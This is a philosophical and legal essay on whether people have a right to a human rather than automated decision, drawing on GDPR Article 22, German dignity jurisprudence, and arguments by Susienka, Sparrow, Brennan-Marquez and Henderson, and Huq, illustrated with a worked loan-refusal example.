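# Human dignity and automated decisions: the right to a human decision and the limits of AI surveillance

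## Automated decisions, dignity and depersonalisation

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes alone or with little human involvement. Banks use software in this way to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public authorities to decide who gets a benefit. Some legislators, judges and philosophers think people in such cases have a right to a human decision, meaning that a person must make the decision instead of the software or be available to decide the case again.

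One argument for the right to a human decision appeals to human dignity. Its defenders worry about depersonalisation, which happens when an organisation treats someone as a file, a score or a member of a category rather than as a particular individual. Unlike the more familiar complaints about error and bias, this objection, if sound, applies even when the software gets the answer right.

### A loan application

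Suppose someone applies online for a loan. The lender's software takes the answers on the form, adds any records of earlier arrears or insolvency, and compares the result with data on past borrowers. It estimates the applicant's risk of default at 60%. The lender refuses everyone above 50%, so the software sends a refusal.

Calculating the 60% is an example of profiling, which means using data about a person to evaluate or predict something about them, such as reliability or risk. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities drew up together, describe three stages, in which an organisation collects data, analyses it for correlations, and applies a correlation to an individual. In one of the guidelines' hypothetical cases, a credit card company lowers a customer's limit because of an analysis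 of other people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores.

Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, objects to calling it "prediction" when software assigns an applicant to a category. The category is often built from other people's data, and nobody has examined the applicant individually to work out what they are likely to do.

If the score is calibrated, about 60 of every 100 applicants with a score of 60% would default and about 40 would repay. The lender cannot tell which are which, and refuses all 100. A refusal can be "correct" in the sense that the score was calibrated and the lender applied its rule without error, or in the sense that this applicant would have defaulted. Nobody finds out whether the applicant would have defaulted, because the lender never makes the loan. Defenders of the dignity argument intend it to hold for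 refusals that are correct in either sense.

The 50% threshold is a separate matter, since data about borrowers cannot settle it. A lender that earns *g* on a repaid loan and loses *l* on a default breaks even on average when (1 − *p*)*g* = *pl*, where *p* is the risk of default, so its threshold is *g*/(*g* + *l*). A threshold of 50% therefore suits a lender whose gains and losses are the same size. One that earns £10 on a good loan and loses £90 on a bad one should refuse applicants whose risk of default is above 10%. Real lenders are usually closer to the second case, and 50% is used here only to make the arithmetic easy. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka points out that setting such a cut-off involves a choice. A bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging each person accurately, and may accept that it will turn away some low-risk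 borrowers.

### Where the human comes in

The refusal described so far is a solely automated decision because no human took a meaningful part in it. If the software instead passes the score to a loan officer, who reads the file, phones the applicant about an employment gap and then makes up their own mind, the decision is a human one guided by a score, even if the officer also refuses. In a third case, the software refuses at once, but the applicant can ask for review by a person who has the authority and information to change the result.

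These arrangements are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. According to the Article 29 Working Party, human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture", so an officer who routinely passes on the software's results without influencing them does not count. The officer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data. The main European rule on the subject, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee confirm whatever the software decides. A refusal that was solely automated when it was issued also remains so if the applicant is offered a review, because the review is a safeguard that comes afterwards.

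Automation and profiling can also occur separately. If an authority issues a speeding fine on camera evidence alone, it has automated the decision without profiling the driver. If it sets the amount by monitoring the driver's habits over time, it has done both. Conversely, a clerk with a printed table of scores could refuse the loan as mechanically as any computer. Some of the complaints below are about the machine, while others are about the score and would apply to the clerk as well.

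### What dignity means here

"Dignity" has had many meanings, and its use for a worth or status that everyone has without earning it is fairly recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the English word mostly meant elevated rank until about 1830–1850 and had no settled use in this universal sense. The debate over automated decisions relies on the universal sense, but its participants define it differently, and the differences matter for the loan case.

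The oldest of these goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that we must treat persons always as ends and never merely as means. *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* (Hanna and Kazim, 2021) begins its argument by quoting Kant's contrast between dignity and price, in which anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while nothing can replace what has dignity. The word "merely" matters because a lender can use an applicant to earn interest, and the applicant can use the lender to buy a car, without either wronging the other. A Kantian complaint about a correct refusal therefore has to be narrower than the complaint that the lender used the applicant. It might be that the lender regards any two people at 60% as interchangeable, and makes the 40 in every 100 who would have repaid go without a loan to protect its loan book.

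Hanna and Kazim argue that nobody could rationally consent to treatment that singles them out "only as a mere token of some identity-type". But their example is a beheading for one's ethnicity or beliefs, which is very different from a credit refusal. It is also doubtful that a lender who declines to deal with someone is using that person at all.

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) keeps the old idea of rank and extends it to everyone. He argues that people of lower standing gradually took over the privileges of the nobility by reinterpreting them as human rights, so that everyone now holds a high legal and social status. In the version that Waldron, Dimock and colleagues published as a book in 2012, part of that status is that the law treats people as capable of presenting and arguing a point of view. *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012) finds the same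 respect in law's procedures and its reliance on argument.

A two-line refusal from a no-reply address could be accurate and still offend against dignity in this sense, because it gives the applicant no standing to answer. A bank could also offend against dignity by giving wealthy customers a manager to talk to and everyone else only a score. But Waldron was writing about law, so anyone who applies his argument to a private lender has to explain why the lender owes its customers a hearing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his further claim that law is the natural home of dignity has also met resistance, partly because people talk about dignity just as readily in morals and politics.

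In 1977 the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that we call "respect". Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits. Recognition respect is what we owe to anyone simply because they are a person, and it consists in giving that fact its proper weight when we decide what to do. A bad credit score is something like a low appraisal, which is fine if the evidence supports it. Whether refusing the applicant a loan shows recognition respect depends on the deliberation behind the refusal. If nobody deliberated about the applicant, nobody gave any weight to their being a person, and the refusal is disrespectful however accurate it is. Susienka makes this argument about decisions such as a life sentence or the denial of cover for a life-saving treatment. It is less clear whether refusing a loan is serious enough for the argument to apply.

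People did deliberate when they chose the data and the threshold, and they may have thought hard about fairness to applicants, but they did not think about this applicant. Much of the disagreement over automated decisions is about whether that is a real loss. Darwall later tied recognition respect to the authority persons have to make claims on one another directly, which brings it close to Waldron's view. On this account, the applicant lacks somebody to address who has to answer.

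### The object formula and the Microcensus order

German constitutional law has an unusually developed version of these ideas. The first article of the Basic Law, which was West Germany's constitution from 1949 and now applies to the whole country, declares that human dignity is inviolable. Mahlmann, in *The Basic Law at 60* (2010), attributes the special place of that guarantee largely to the Nazi past. The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig developed a test for breaches of it in the mid-twentieth century. He started from Kant's rule about ends and means, as Bratiloveanu notes in *Objektformel* (2014). Under this test, known as the "object formula", the state violates a person's dignity by treating them as a mere object.

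The Federal Constitutional Court, the final authority on the Basic Law, applied the formula to data collection in a case about survey questions on holiday travel. From 1956 to 1962 West Germany ran a "microcensus", a compulsory survey covering 1% of the population in one quarter of each year and 0.1% in each of the others. In 1960 parliament added the holiday questions. Households had to state who had gone away for five days or more, when, where and how they had travelled, and whether they had stayed in, for example, a health resort, a youth hostel or a relative's house. One woman in a sampled district in Bavaria refused to let the officials in or to answer the 60 questions on the forms, and the district office fined her 100 marks. She challenged the fine in the local court, which thought that the holiday questions invaded her privacy and referred the case to the Constitutional Court.

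In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not claim the power to compulsorily register and catalogue a person's entire personality. Doing so would treat the person as "a commodity that can be analysed in every respect", even if the data were made anonymous. The fuller text of the decision, *Microcensus Case* (1969), explains that people need an inner space where they can retreat and be left alone. Official inspection of that space can inhibit the free development of personality through psychological pressure, even if the officials pass no judgement on what they find. The court added that even a modern industrial state must respect limits to administrative "depersonalisation".

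The judges still upheld the survey. They reasoned that holidays are part of private life but not secret by nature, because an outsider could have found out where the family went and how it travelled without asking, though with much more trouble. They also relied on the statute's safeguards, which banned the publication of individual answers, made it a crime for officials to disclose them, and exempted those officials from their usual duty to inform the tax authorities.

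Not all of this carries over to the loan. Nobody in the microcensus stood to lose anything because of their answers, as the statisticians wanted only totals. A lender wants a score for one named applicant, so the anonymity that counted in the survey's favour is missing. On the other hand, a repayment record is hardly an intimate secret, and one lender's file falls far short of describing a whole personality. The object formula is also addressed mainly to the state, although Orwat reports a 2019 ruling in which the court accepted that fundamental rights can bind a dominant private company almost as strictly. Computers have changed the setting too, and the Federal Constitutional Court (1983) observed in its Census judgment that automatic data processing had altered how people saw such surveys.

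A more basic difficulty is that the formula is very short. Everyone is an object of state action some of the time; a taxpayer has to pay whether or not the tax suits them. The court conceded this in a 1970 telephone-tapping case, and held that treatment violates dignity only if it also calls the person's quality as a subject into question or arbitrarily disregards their dignity. Arthur Schopenhauer had similarly complained, in a passage that Mahlmann quotes, that Kant's original needed special explanation and modification for every case to which anyone applied it. One suggestion for making the test more usable, which Orwat takes from the lawyer Wolfram Höfling, is to ask whether some compensating mechanism still secures the person's standing as a subject. On that reading, the result would depend largely on whether the refused applicant can have a human review the decision.

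### Proportionality, and rights that allow no weighing

The court decided that the holiday questions did not violate dignity, then asked whether they were proportionate. Proportionality is the usual test for a limit on a right. The limit must serve a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Finally, the harm it does must not outweigh its benefit.

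The government wanted the figures for its economic and transport policy, and to check its data on the balance of payments for travel. The judges in the *Microcensus Case* thought a survey was at least not plainly unsuitable for these purposes. They also accepted that it could be compulsory, because even a few refusals could spoil a sample's results, and they did not think the burden on each household was excessive.

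Dignity is not subject to this test. According to the 1969 order, the state may not violate it by any measure, including a law, however much the public would gain. Outside that protected core, the legislature may limit the right to develop one's personality freely, provided that it does so proportionately. A German court must therefore first decide whether a measure violates dignity, and it weighs costs and benefits only if the measure does not.

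Much therefore depends on the first question, and lawyers have taken opposing approaches. In *Große Würde, kleine Münze*, published in the newspaper FAZ in 2001, the constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier wrote that broad readings had made the dignity clause an everyday argument and that Dürig's formula did little to confine it to exceptional cases. Others have tried to make the guarantee less rigid. Mahlmann describes a proposal to divide dignity into a core and a periphery that the state could limit more freely. The proposal could have allowed torture, and the commentator who had defended that result stopped defending it after heavy criticism.

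For the loan, the difference is practical. If a solely automated refusal violated dignity in the German sense, no gain in speed or accuracy could justify it, and a public lender would have to stop issuing such refusals. If it only limits some other right, the lender can point to cheaper credit and fewer bad debts, and a court would ask whether something milder, such as a review on request, would serve the lender's purpose as well.

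### What the lender owes the applicant

Some philosophers, including Susienka, hold that a human must make at least some high-stakes decisions, because the person affected is entitled to a person's judgement as well as a correct result. Others hold that a lender, for example, owes a loan applicant the most accurate and fair decision it can manage, whether a person or a program makes it. A third group cares less about who decides, and holds that the applicant must get reasons, a hearing and a real chance to overturn a refusal.

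## The argument that a person must decide

Susienka's argument applies even to a system that always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She focuses on relationships that already carry duties, such as a judge's to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient, and leaves aside weapons and self-driving cars, where there is often no time for a person to take over.

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

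1. Some decisions can change the course of a person's life, and the one who has to make them already has duties to that person because of their role.
2. In such cases the decision-maker owes the person recognition respect.
3. Recognition respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision.
4. A machine cannot bear it.
5. So if a machine decides, the person does not receive the respect they have a claim to, even if the decision is right.

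The third step needs the most explanation. A program can recommend a sentence on the basis of many earlier cases, but somebody still has to apply the recommendation to this defendant. Bearing the moral weight of that judgement means endorsing it as one's own, knowing what it will mean for the defendant's life. A judge who reads out the program's answer without endorsing it has only reported a result. Susienka also thinks a judge ought to feel this weight, and that something is wrong with one who feels nothing about a life sentence.

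Susienka's complaint differs from wanting someone to blame, because it remains even when the software makes no mistake and there is nobody to sue. A statute could provide someone to blame by naming a company for the defendant to sue over the software's mistakes, but that would not answer the complaint. Nor would sending every defendant to the same machine, which would treat them all alike without anyone recognising any of them.

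It is slightly imprecise to say that this injures dignity, since nobody in the debate thinks a machine can lower a person's worth. Tamez and Symons point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026) that dignity, in the sense of inherent worth, stays the same however people are treated. They argue that if it is wrong to leave frail people in the care of robots, it is wrong because it fails to recognise that worth. Susienka means something similar when she calls treatment degrading.

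She leaves public debate to decide which cases should carry a right to a human decision, and expects them to concern liberty, health and relationships. That probably excludes the loan applicant, who has no earlier relationship with the lender and can try elsewhere. Foreclosure on a mortgage is a better candidate, because the borrower may have dealt with the bank for years and stands to lose their home. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) gives foreclosure as an example of a decision that should take account of its effect on the owners.

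### What happens to the people who hand over decisions

Susienka also argues that handing over such decisions degrades the people who hand them over. A judge who must sentence someone in person has to face what the law does to people, and may come to think the punishment is too harsh. Drawing on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, she argues that any statement of what the law requires, at least in a free society, also raises the question of whether to follow it. Her examples include people who refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act and juries that declined to apply a law. If software applied the law, fewer people would have to confront that question.

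The philosopher John Dewey thought that democracies break down when citizens lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka fears that people who let AI decide for them will also lose it, along with the capacities that moral judgement needs. De Groot (2019) had already made the point briefly in *AI-infused decisions*, describing dignity as mutual, so that someone who withholds humane treatment from another person diminishes their own dignity.

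This is partly a prediction about what people will become, and Susienka supports it with an analogy to Dewey's excluded citizens instead of measurements. The prediction is plausible for a judge who no longer sentences anyone, but much less so for a bank employee who no longer reads loan applications and does something else all day. Tamez and Symons defend a narrower claim, that judges have a social dignity which comes with their office and can rise or fall. This dignity depends on judges giving reasons for their decisions, so an opaque system that reasoned for them would lower it. But Tamez and Symons accept that it might be good for some roles to lose dignity.

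If judges need practice to stay good at judging, a society has a reason to give it to them, much as airlines have a reason to make pilots fly by hand. A defendant could still object to spending extra years in prison because the judge needed practice. The second claim therefore supports a policy of keeping people involved in judgement, but it does not show that any particular defendant has a right to a human decision.

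### Why a machine might be unable to bear the weight

For the fourth step, Susienka relies partly on a 2015 article about autonomous weapons by Purves and colleagues. They hold that moral judgement requires at least one of four abilities: "wide reflective equilibrium" (adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together), seeing certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, and having moral experiences with a particular felt quality. They deny that a machine could have any of these, even in principle.

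Any one of the abilities might be enough, so the argument succeeds only if machines lack them all. Reflective equilibrium is the hardest to deny them, because a language model can already revise a stated principle when a user presents a counterexample. Anyone who calls this mere imitation has to explain what is missing. If the answer is that the model feels nothing, the argument depends entirely on the last item in the list.

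Sparrow makes a different argument, following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car crash. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam does not know what to do, so he installs an app that can very accurately reproduce the advice of a panel of ethics experts. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

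Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage, and with Charles, who leaves a noisy engine to a reliable garage. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, but Adam seems shallow, even though his app is just as reliable. Sparrow's explanation is that anyone competent could solve Brian's problem for him, whereas Adam's is a problem for Adam in particular. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, not the app's reasoning.

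A machine could not take Adam's place because it could not have such a problem. Its existence cannot be "blighted by guilt", so its decisions are not decisions *for it* in the way Adam's is for him. Sparrow adds that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life of the person giving it, which is why the same sentence can be profound from a wise person and banal on a tea towel. The large improvements in AI since 2021 do not affect the example, because the app was already as good as the experts.

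The comparison helps to divide a decision into parts. Whether a defendant is likely to reoffend is a question like Brian's, because it has an answer and it does not matter who supplies it. Whether to keep the defendant in prison because of that likelihood is more like Adam's. So a court could accept Sparrow's argument and still use software for its forecasts, provided that a judge decided what to do about them.

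Sparrow's view that the designers or users of a system remain responsible for whatever it does also creates a difficulty for Susienka, since it may seem to imply that somebody always bears the weight of an automated decision. She could reply that being responsible for a sentencing system that handles ten thousand defendants is not the same as endorsing a particular sentence for a particular defendant, and that responsibility alone does not provide the missing attention to the individual. That reply seems correct, but she would then have to show that this attention matters so much.

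Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives a specifically legal version of the fourth step in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024). Even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case, the prediction would come from correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts, and a valid judicial decision has to rest on a rationale. A language model can write out a rationale along with its answer, so the objection would have to be that the stated reasons did not produce the answer, which is sometimes true of human judges too. The argument also matters less for a lender, who does not have to justify a refusal the way a court has to justify a sentence.

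### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, wanted a defence of human judgement that better technology would not undermine. They thought the common argument that humans should stay involved because they notice errors machines miss was plausible at the time, but expected it to weaken as machines improved.

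Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their alternative on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be exposed to the effects of similar decisions, so that the participants could in principle change places. They therefore say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Jurors, for example, know that they could one day be defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not think the jury trial came about for this reason, but they think the possibility of changing places explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons for keeping it.

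A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, connects this with the rule of law, under which anyone who dispenses justice must be subject to the laws they apply. The reviewer says that some of the strongest enthusiasm for computed judgements of guilt or "trustworthiness" is found in authoritarian legal systems.

This argument does not depend on what machines can feel, since an AI with a rich inner life would still fail the test if it could not go to prison. But the possibility of changing places is often rather theoretical. A well-paid judge who sentences someone for stealing food could legally be tried for the same offence, but is very unlikely to be. If the legal possibility is enough, then the legislators who authorise a sentencing program and the engineers who write it also meet the condition, because the program could sentence them. A defender of the argument has to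 insist that the person who decides the particular case must be able to change places with the person being sentenced.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. If its purpose is, for example, to stop punishments from becoming harsher than people would accept for themselves, a legislature whose own members were subject to the AI judges might achieve that. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges.

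I think this reply succeeds against anyone who values role-reversibility only for its effects. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) point to mercy, which would be harder to replace. They argue that being able to change places makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A program could reduce the sentence of every defendant who cares for a sick parent, but that would be a more lenient rule. Mercy seems to require someone who could insist on the full penalty and chooses not to.

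Still, a judge who is free to show mercy can show it selectively. Judges can more easily imagine changing places with a defendant who went to the same sort of school. A defendant who expects the judge to see them as a stranger may reasonably prefer a court that shows no mercy to anyone. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have identified something that automation would remove, but whether a defendant should regret losing it depends on how judges distribute mercy.

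### Emotion and "awful humans"

That last worry is an example of the "Awful Human Argument", which Solove and Matsumi (2024) describe in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* as the claim that people decide so badly that machines can do better. They also discuss the "Better Together Argument", which recommends using machines to improve human decisions. They think both arguments are far too optimistic when the decision is about a human being.

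In a 2023 draft, Solove and Matsumi wrote that such decisions involve "special emotional and moral considerations" that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. They also suggested that some of the human traits that cause serious problems in decision-making have great virtues. Sympathy, for example, can bias an official but can also lead them to ask why a claimant missed an appointment. Solove and Matsumi were also concerned that automated decisions rely too much on what organisations can easily quantify, and they argued that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. A college that switches to selecting students by test scores alone may speed up its procedure, but it also changes which students it is looking for.

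These points are easier to accept than Susienka's, but better technology could also weaken them more easily. The objection about quantifiable data was strongest against systems that read only numbers and tick-boxes. Software that can read a claimant's letter or the transcript of a hearing can take in a good deal of what those systems missed. If omitting qualitative evidence is a problem because it makes decisions worse, then the objection is about accuracy and a better machine would overcome it, whereas Susienka's argument would still apply to that machine.

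### Objections

Many human decisions are nothing like those Susienka describes. A magistrate with forty cases to hear in a morning may barely look up, and a benefits official may copy a standard paragraph into a refusal without thinking about the claimant. If bearing the moral weight of a decision requires awareness of what it means for someone's life, these officials do not bear it either.

Susienka can say that such officials are failing in a duty, whereas a machine has no such duty to fail in and could never do any better. She does say that respect goes unmet when nobody acknowledges the weight. This saves the argument, but at a price. A right to a decision by just any human would not secure what she wants. It would have to be a right to the attention of a conscientious person with enough time, which costs more than a right to a signature and is harder to enforce. If the only alternatives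 on offer are the machine and the official who copies paragraphs, her argument gives the claimant little reason to choose the official. (She is also sceptical about adding a human supervisor to an automated system, partly because supervisors tend to defer to the machine.)

Susienka considers a second objection, that her argument unfairly assumes AI systems are not agents. She accepts that many of them have rudimentary agency, in that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she sees no reason to expect even the more autonomous ones to become capable of self-reflection and recognition. If they did, she says, people would still have to ask whether they should hand this responsibility to an agent who lacks the obligations that humans have to one another.

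The first part of her answer is a forecast and may turn out to be wrong. The second is less convincing than it looks. A newly appointed judge has no special obligation to a defendant until the court assigns the case, and the role then creates one. If an AI really were a moral agent, it is not obvious why the role could not create the same obligation for it. Susienka could still appeal to shared vulnerability, which she thinks makes compassion possible, or to role-reversibility. Sparrow goes further and says that if machines acquired the expressive bodies and the place in daily life that would make their remorse credible, it would be unclear whether they were still machines. That protects the claim in his title, but largely by definition, and a defendant who faced one of these beings would want to know whether it could judge them, whatever it was called. The objection therefore does not defeat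 the argument today, but it makes the fourth step provisional.

The most damaging objection is that a machine may decide more accurately than a person. Suppose a conscientious judge wrongly imprisons 10 of every 100 defendants and a machine wrongly imprisons 5. Requiring a human judge would then mean five more wrongful imprisonments for every 100 defendants. A defendant who does not yet know whether they will be one of the five has a strong reason to choose the machine, and it would be odd to tell them that their dignity requires the judge.

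Susienka has no rule for such cases, because her argument assumes from the start that the machine and the experts agree. It shows at most that a human decision is better when the results are equal, and does not settle how many errors we should accept to have one. She concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that some people might prefer it, such as those who have faced bias in a country whose courts have a history of it. She does not want to stop them.

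With those concessions, the defendant may insist on a human decision but does not have to. This optional right survives the objection because it lets people accept a greater risk of error if they prefer a human decision. The objection still defeats a compulsory human decision when the machine is clearly more accurate. Real machines may or may not be more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe research on risk tools in criminal courts as so fragmented that it is hard to tell what anyone knows. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that people need a well-calibrated machine decision more than a human one.

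### "People like me"

Susienka also has a complaint that does not depend on who judges her. A statistical system would judge her by her postcode or what her parents did. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case, "not a report about people like me in certain limited respects."

Orwat uses the term statistical discrimination for cases where an organisation judges something hard to find out, such as whether a particular pilot can still fly safely, by something easy to find out, such as the pilot's age. This procedure does not guarantee justice in the particular case. Geddes argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022) that it conflicts with the law's own commitment to evaluating the individual carefully. Courts have traditionally earned trust through such evaluation, while predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population.

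In the loan example, 40 of the refused applicants would have repaid, but the lender turned each of them down because the other 60 would have defaulted.

Susienka overstates the point when she writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A lender that knows only what is on an applicant's form can learn from a probability what odds to expect. If she were right, a patient would learn nothing from hearing that an operation kills one in three people with their condition.

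The legal theorist Frederick Schauer answered this kind of complaint in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) by arguing that all judgement generalises, even when it seems to be about the individual. Suppose that the loan officer phones the applicant, hears a frank explanation of a gap in their employment, and decides to trust them. The officer is relying on the belief that people who explain themselves in that way usually repay. That belief is based on how other people have behaved, and it may be false of this applicant. The officer has still put the applicant in a group, though a smaller and perhaps better-chosen one.

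This reply succeeds against the claim that using generalisations is wrong in itself, since nobody could then judge anyone. It does not excuse a crude generalisation when a better one is easily available. Nor does it cover every kind of decision. A lender has to predict what an applicant will do, and must use evidence from other people because the applicant has not done it yet. A court is supposed to punish people for what they did. If it adds two years to a sentence because people from the same neighbourhood often reoffend, the defendant can reply that they have not done what those people did. Schauer's point explains why the court cannot forecast without generalising, but it does not show that the court should base punishment on a forecast.

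In a 2011 article, *"We are all different"*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed roughly that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. By this standard, a lender could use a score and still treat the applicant as an individual, but not if it failed to consider an explanation it could easily have asked for.

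If treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information, then a lender treats its customers more as individuals the more it finds out about them. That might include reading their messages and tracking their movements. But the German court in the microcensus case thought that cataloguing a person's whole personality treated them as a thing. The word "reasonably" in his proposal must therefore limit what the lender may collect, as well as what it can afford to collect, and the limits have to come from somewhere else, such as a right to privacy.

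Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a more demanding ideal of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. Taken literally, this is open to Schauer's reply, because humans generalise too.

It is more plausible as a claim about what a decision-maker may take into account. A score uses a fixed list of inputs. Suppose an applicant has arrears because a violent former partner took out loans in their name. The form has a field for arrears but none for how they arose. A person can recognise that this matters, even if they have never met such a case, and conclude that the usual inference from arrears does not hold. A language model that reads the applicant's letter might notice too, so humans are no longer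 the only ones who can. Deciding whether such a fact *ought* to count, when no rule provides for it, looks more like Adam's problem than Brian's, so the earlier arguments for a human decision apply again.

Individual justice can also be inconsistent. The next applicant may have the same history but get a different answer from a less sympathetic officer. A scoring system would at least have treated the two applicants the same, by refusing both.

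### What an interview adds

The lender could respond to the complaint by interviewing everyone, but whether that would help the 40 depends on what the interviews reveal. Suppose the lender earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £100 on each default, which keeps the threshold at 50%.

In the first case, the lender learns from the interviews that half of the 100 applicants have just found steady work. These applicants have a 40% risk of default and the others have an 80% risk, so the average is still 60%. The lender now accepts the 50 with steady work, of whom 30 repay and 20 default. It makes £1,000 and refuses only 10 people who would have repaid, down from 40. The interviews have added information, but they are worth at most £10 each to the lender, which may be why it did not offer them. It could also have got the same information more cheaply by adding a question to the form.

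In the second case, the officer learns from the interviews only that half the applicants are charming, which has no bearing on repayment. The default rate is still 60% in both halves. An officer who ignored charm would refuse everyone, as the software did. An officer who trusted the charming half would lend to 50 people, 30 of whom would default, and the lender would lose £1,000. The charming applicants would enjoy being believed, but the shy ones who would have repaid would now be refused for being shy, which is a worse reason than the software had.

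An interview may also reveal something relevant but too little to change the decision. If it divides the applicants into groups with risks of 55% and 65%, the lender still refuses them all. If the lender used a more realistic threshold of 10%, the interview would have to lower an applicant's risk from 60% to below 10%, and few conversations could do that.

When an interview cannot change the decision, it gives the applicant only attention, though that can be worth having. Someone with a terminal illness will usually want a doctor to tell them in person, even though nothing they say will alter the diagnosis. But the doctor doesn't pretend otherwise. A loan officer who invites an applicant to explain themselves after the refusal is final implies that the explanation could still matter, and the applicant might well find a two-line email more respectful.

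## The argument for a better decision instead of a human one

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against the right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines the possible justifications for the right and finds none sufficient. He considers only government decisions that he thought software could plausibly make. Officials make these decisions in large numbers, they depend on a prediction, and there are plenty of past cases to learn from. They include bail and welfare eligibility but not most trials, because trials raise moral questions that past data cannot answer.

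Huq points out that people are involved in every automated decision, since somebody chose the type of model, the data and the outcome to predict. A right to *some* human involvement would therefore add nothing. The right has to mean that a human gets involved after the software has classified the person, and its defenders have to explain why the timing matters.

### Why Huq rejects the right

One explanation for a right to a human decision would be that people make fewer mistakes than machines. American courts treat accuracy as part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but the Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct result, even in death penalty cases. The law requires a procedure that keeps the overall error rate acceptably low. Huq thinks that machines will often have a lower error rate than people on tasks both can do.

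Another reason for wanting a human decision is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves, whether or not it changes the result. Huq doubts that the law gives this wish much weight. A defendant's right to a lawyer, for example, is mostly a right to choose who will speak for them. People may also want a human to decide because they hope for mercy, but Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy. That is true, but a prisoner can have a right to petition for a pardon without a right to receive one, and the petition is pointless unless somebody has the power to grant it.

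Taking part in a decision may also change the result. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but he argues that if everyone in Taylor's position could demand a review, some of them would be lying, the reviewer could not easily tell which, and people with money or education would be more likely to ask.

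In the loan example, this objection depends on how well the reviewer can tell good payers from defaulters. Of the 100 refused applicants, 40 would have repaid, so the lender makes 40 mistakes. Suppose all 100 ask for a review, and the reviewer accepts half of the good payers and 30% of the defaulters. That corrects 20 mistakes and adds 18, leaving 38. A reviewer who cannot tell the two groups apart and accepts 40% of each corrects 16 mistakes and adds 24, leaving 48. With these numbers, review reduces the total only if the reviewer is more than one and a half times as likely to accept a good payer as a defaulter.

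This arithmetic treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious. In Taylor's case that seems wrong, because a family wrongly refused housing may have nowhere to live. Huq answers that an undeserving claimant takes a benefit that could have gone to a needy one. That holds for a housing waiting list, but much less for a benefit that the state pays to everyone who qualifies.

A third group of justifications concerns what the state owes people, such as reasons for its decisions. Huq observes that the state often acts without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied in advance. But those reasons are for the system as a whole, so Taylor could have learned from them why the agency screens applicants but not why it flagged her.

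When Huq considers the complaint that software judges people by statistics about others, he distinguishes predictions from findings about the past. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith: a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue now, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. Only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been red. If courts punished people on evidence like the owner's, obeying the law would not protect anyone from punishment, so the threat of punishment would deter nobody. Huq regards deterrence as the state's concern rather than the individual's. But a person whom a court would have punished regardless of what they did surely has a complaint too.

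Finally, a right to a human decision might benefit society as a whole. It could slow down a state that would otherwise use its powers too freely, and Huq mentions fully automated drone strikes as a possible example. It might also counteract the power that machine learning gives to organisations with a lot of data. Huq sympathises with these aims, but doubts that individuals can achieve them by exercising their rights one at a time.

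### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq concludes that when a machine is flawed, people are owed a better machine. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. His sense of "well-calibrated" is broader than the statistical property described earlier. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves most of the detail to later work.

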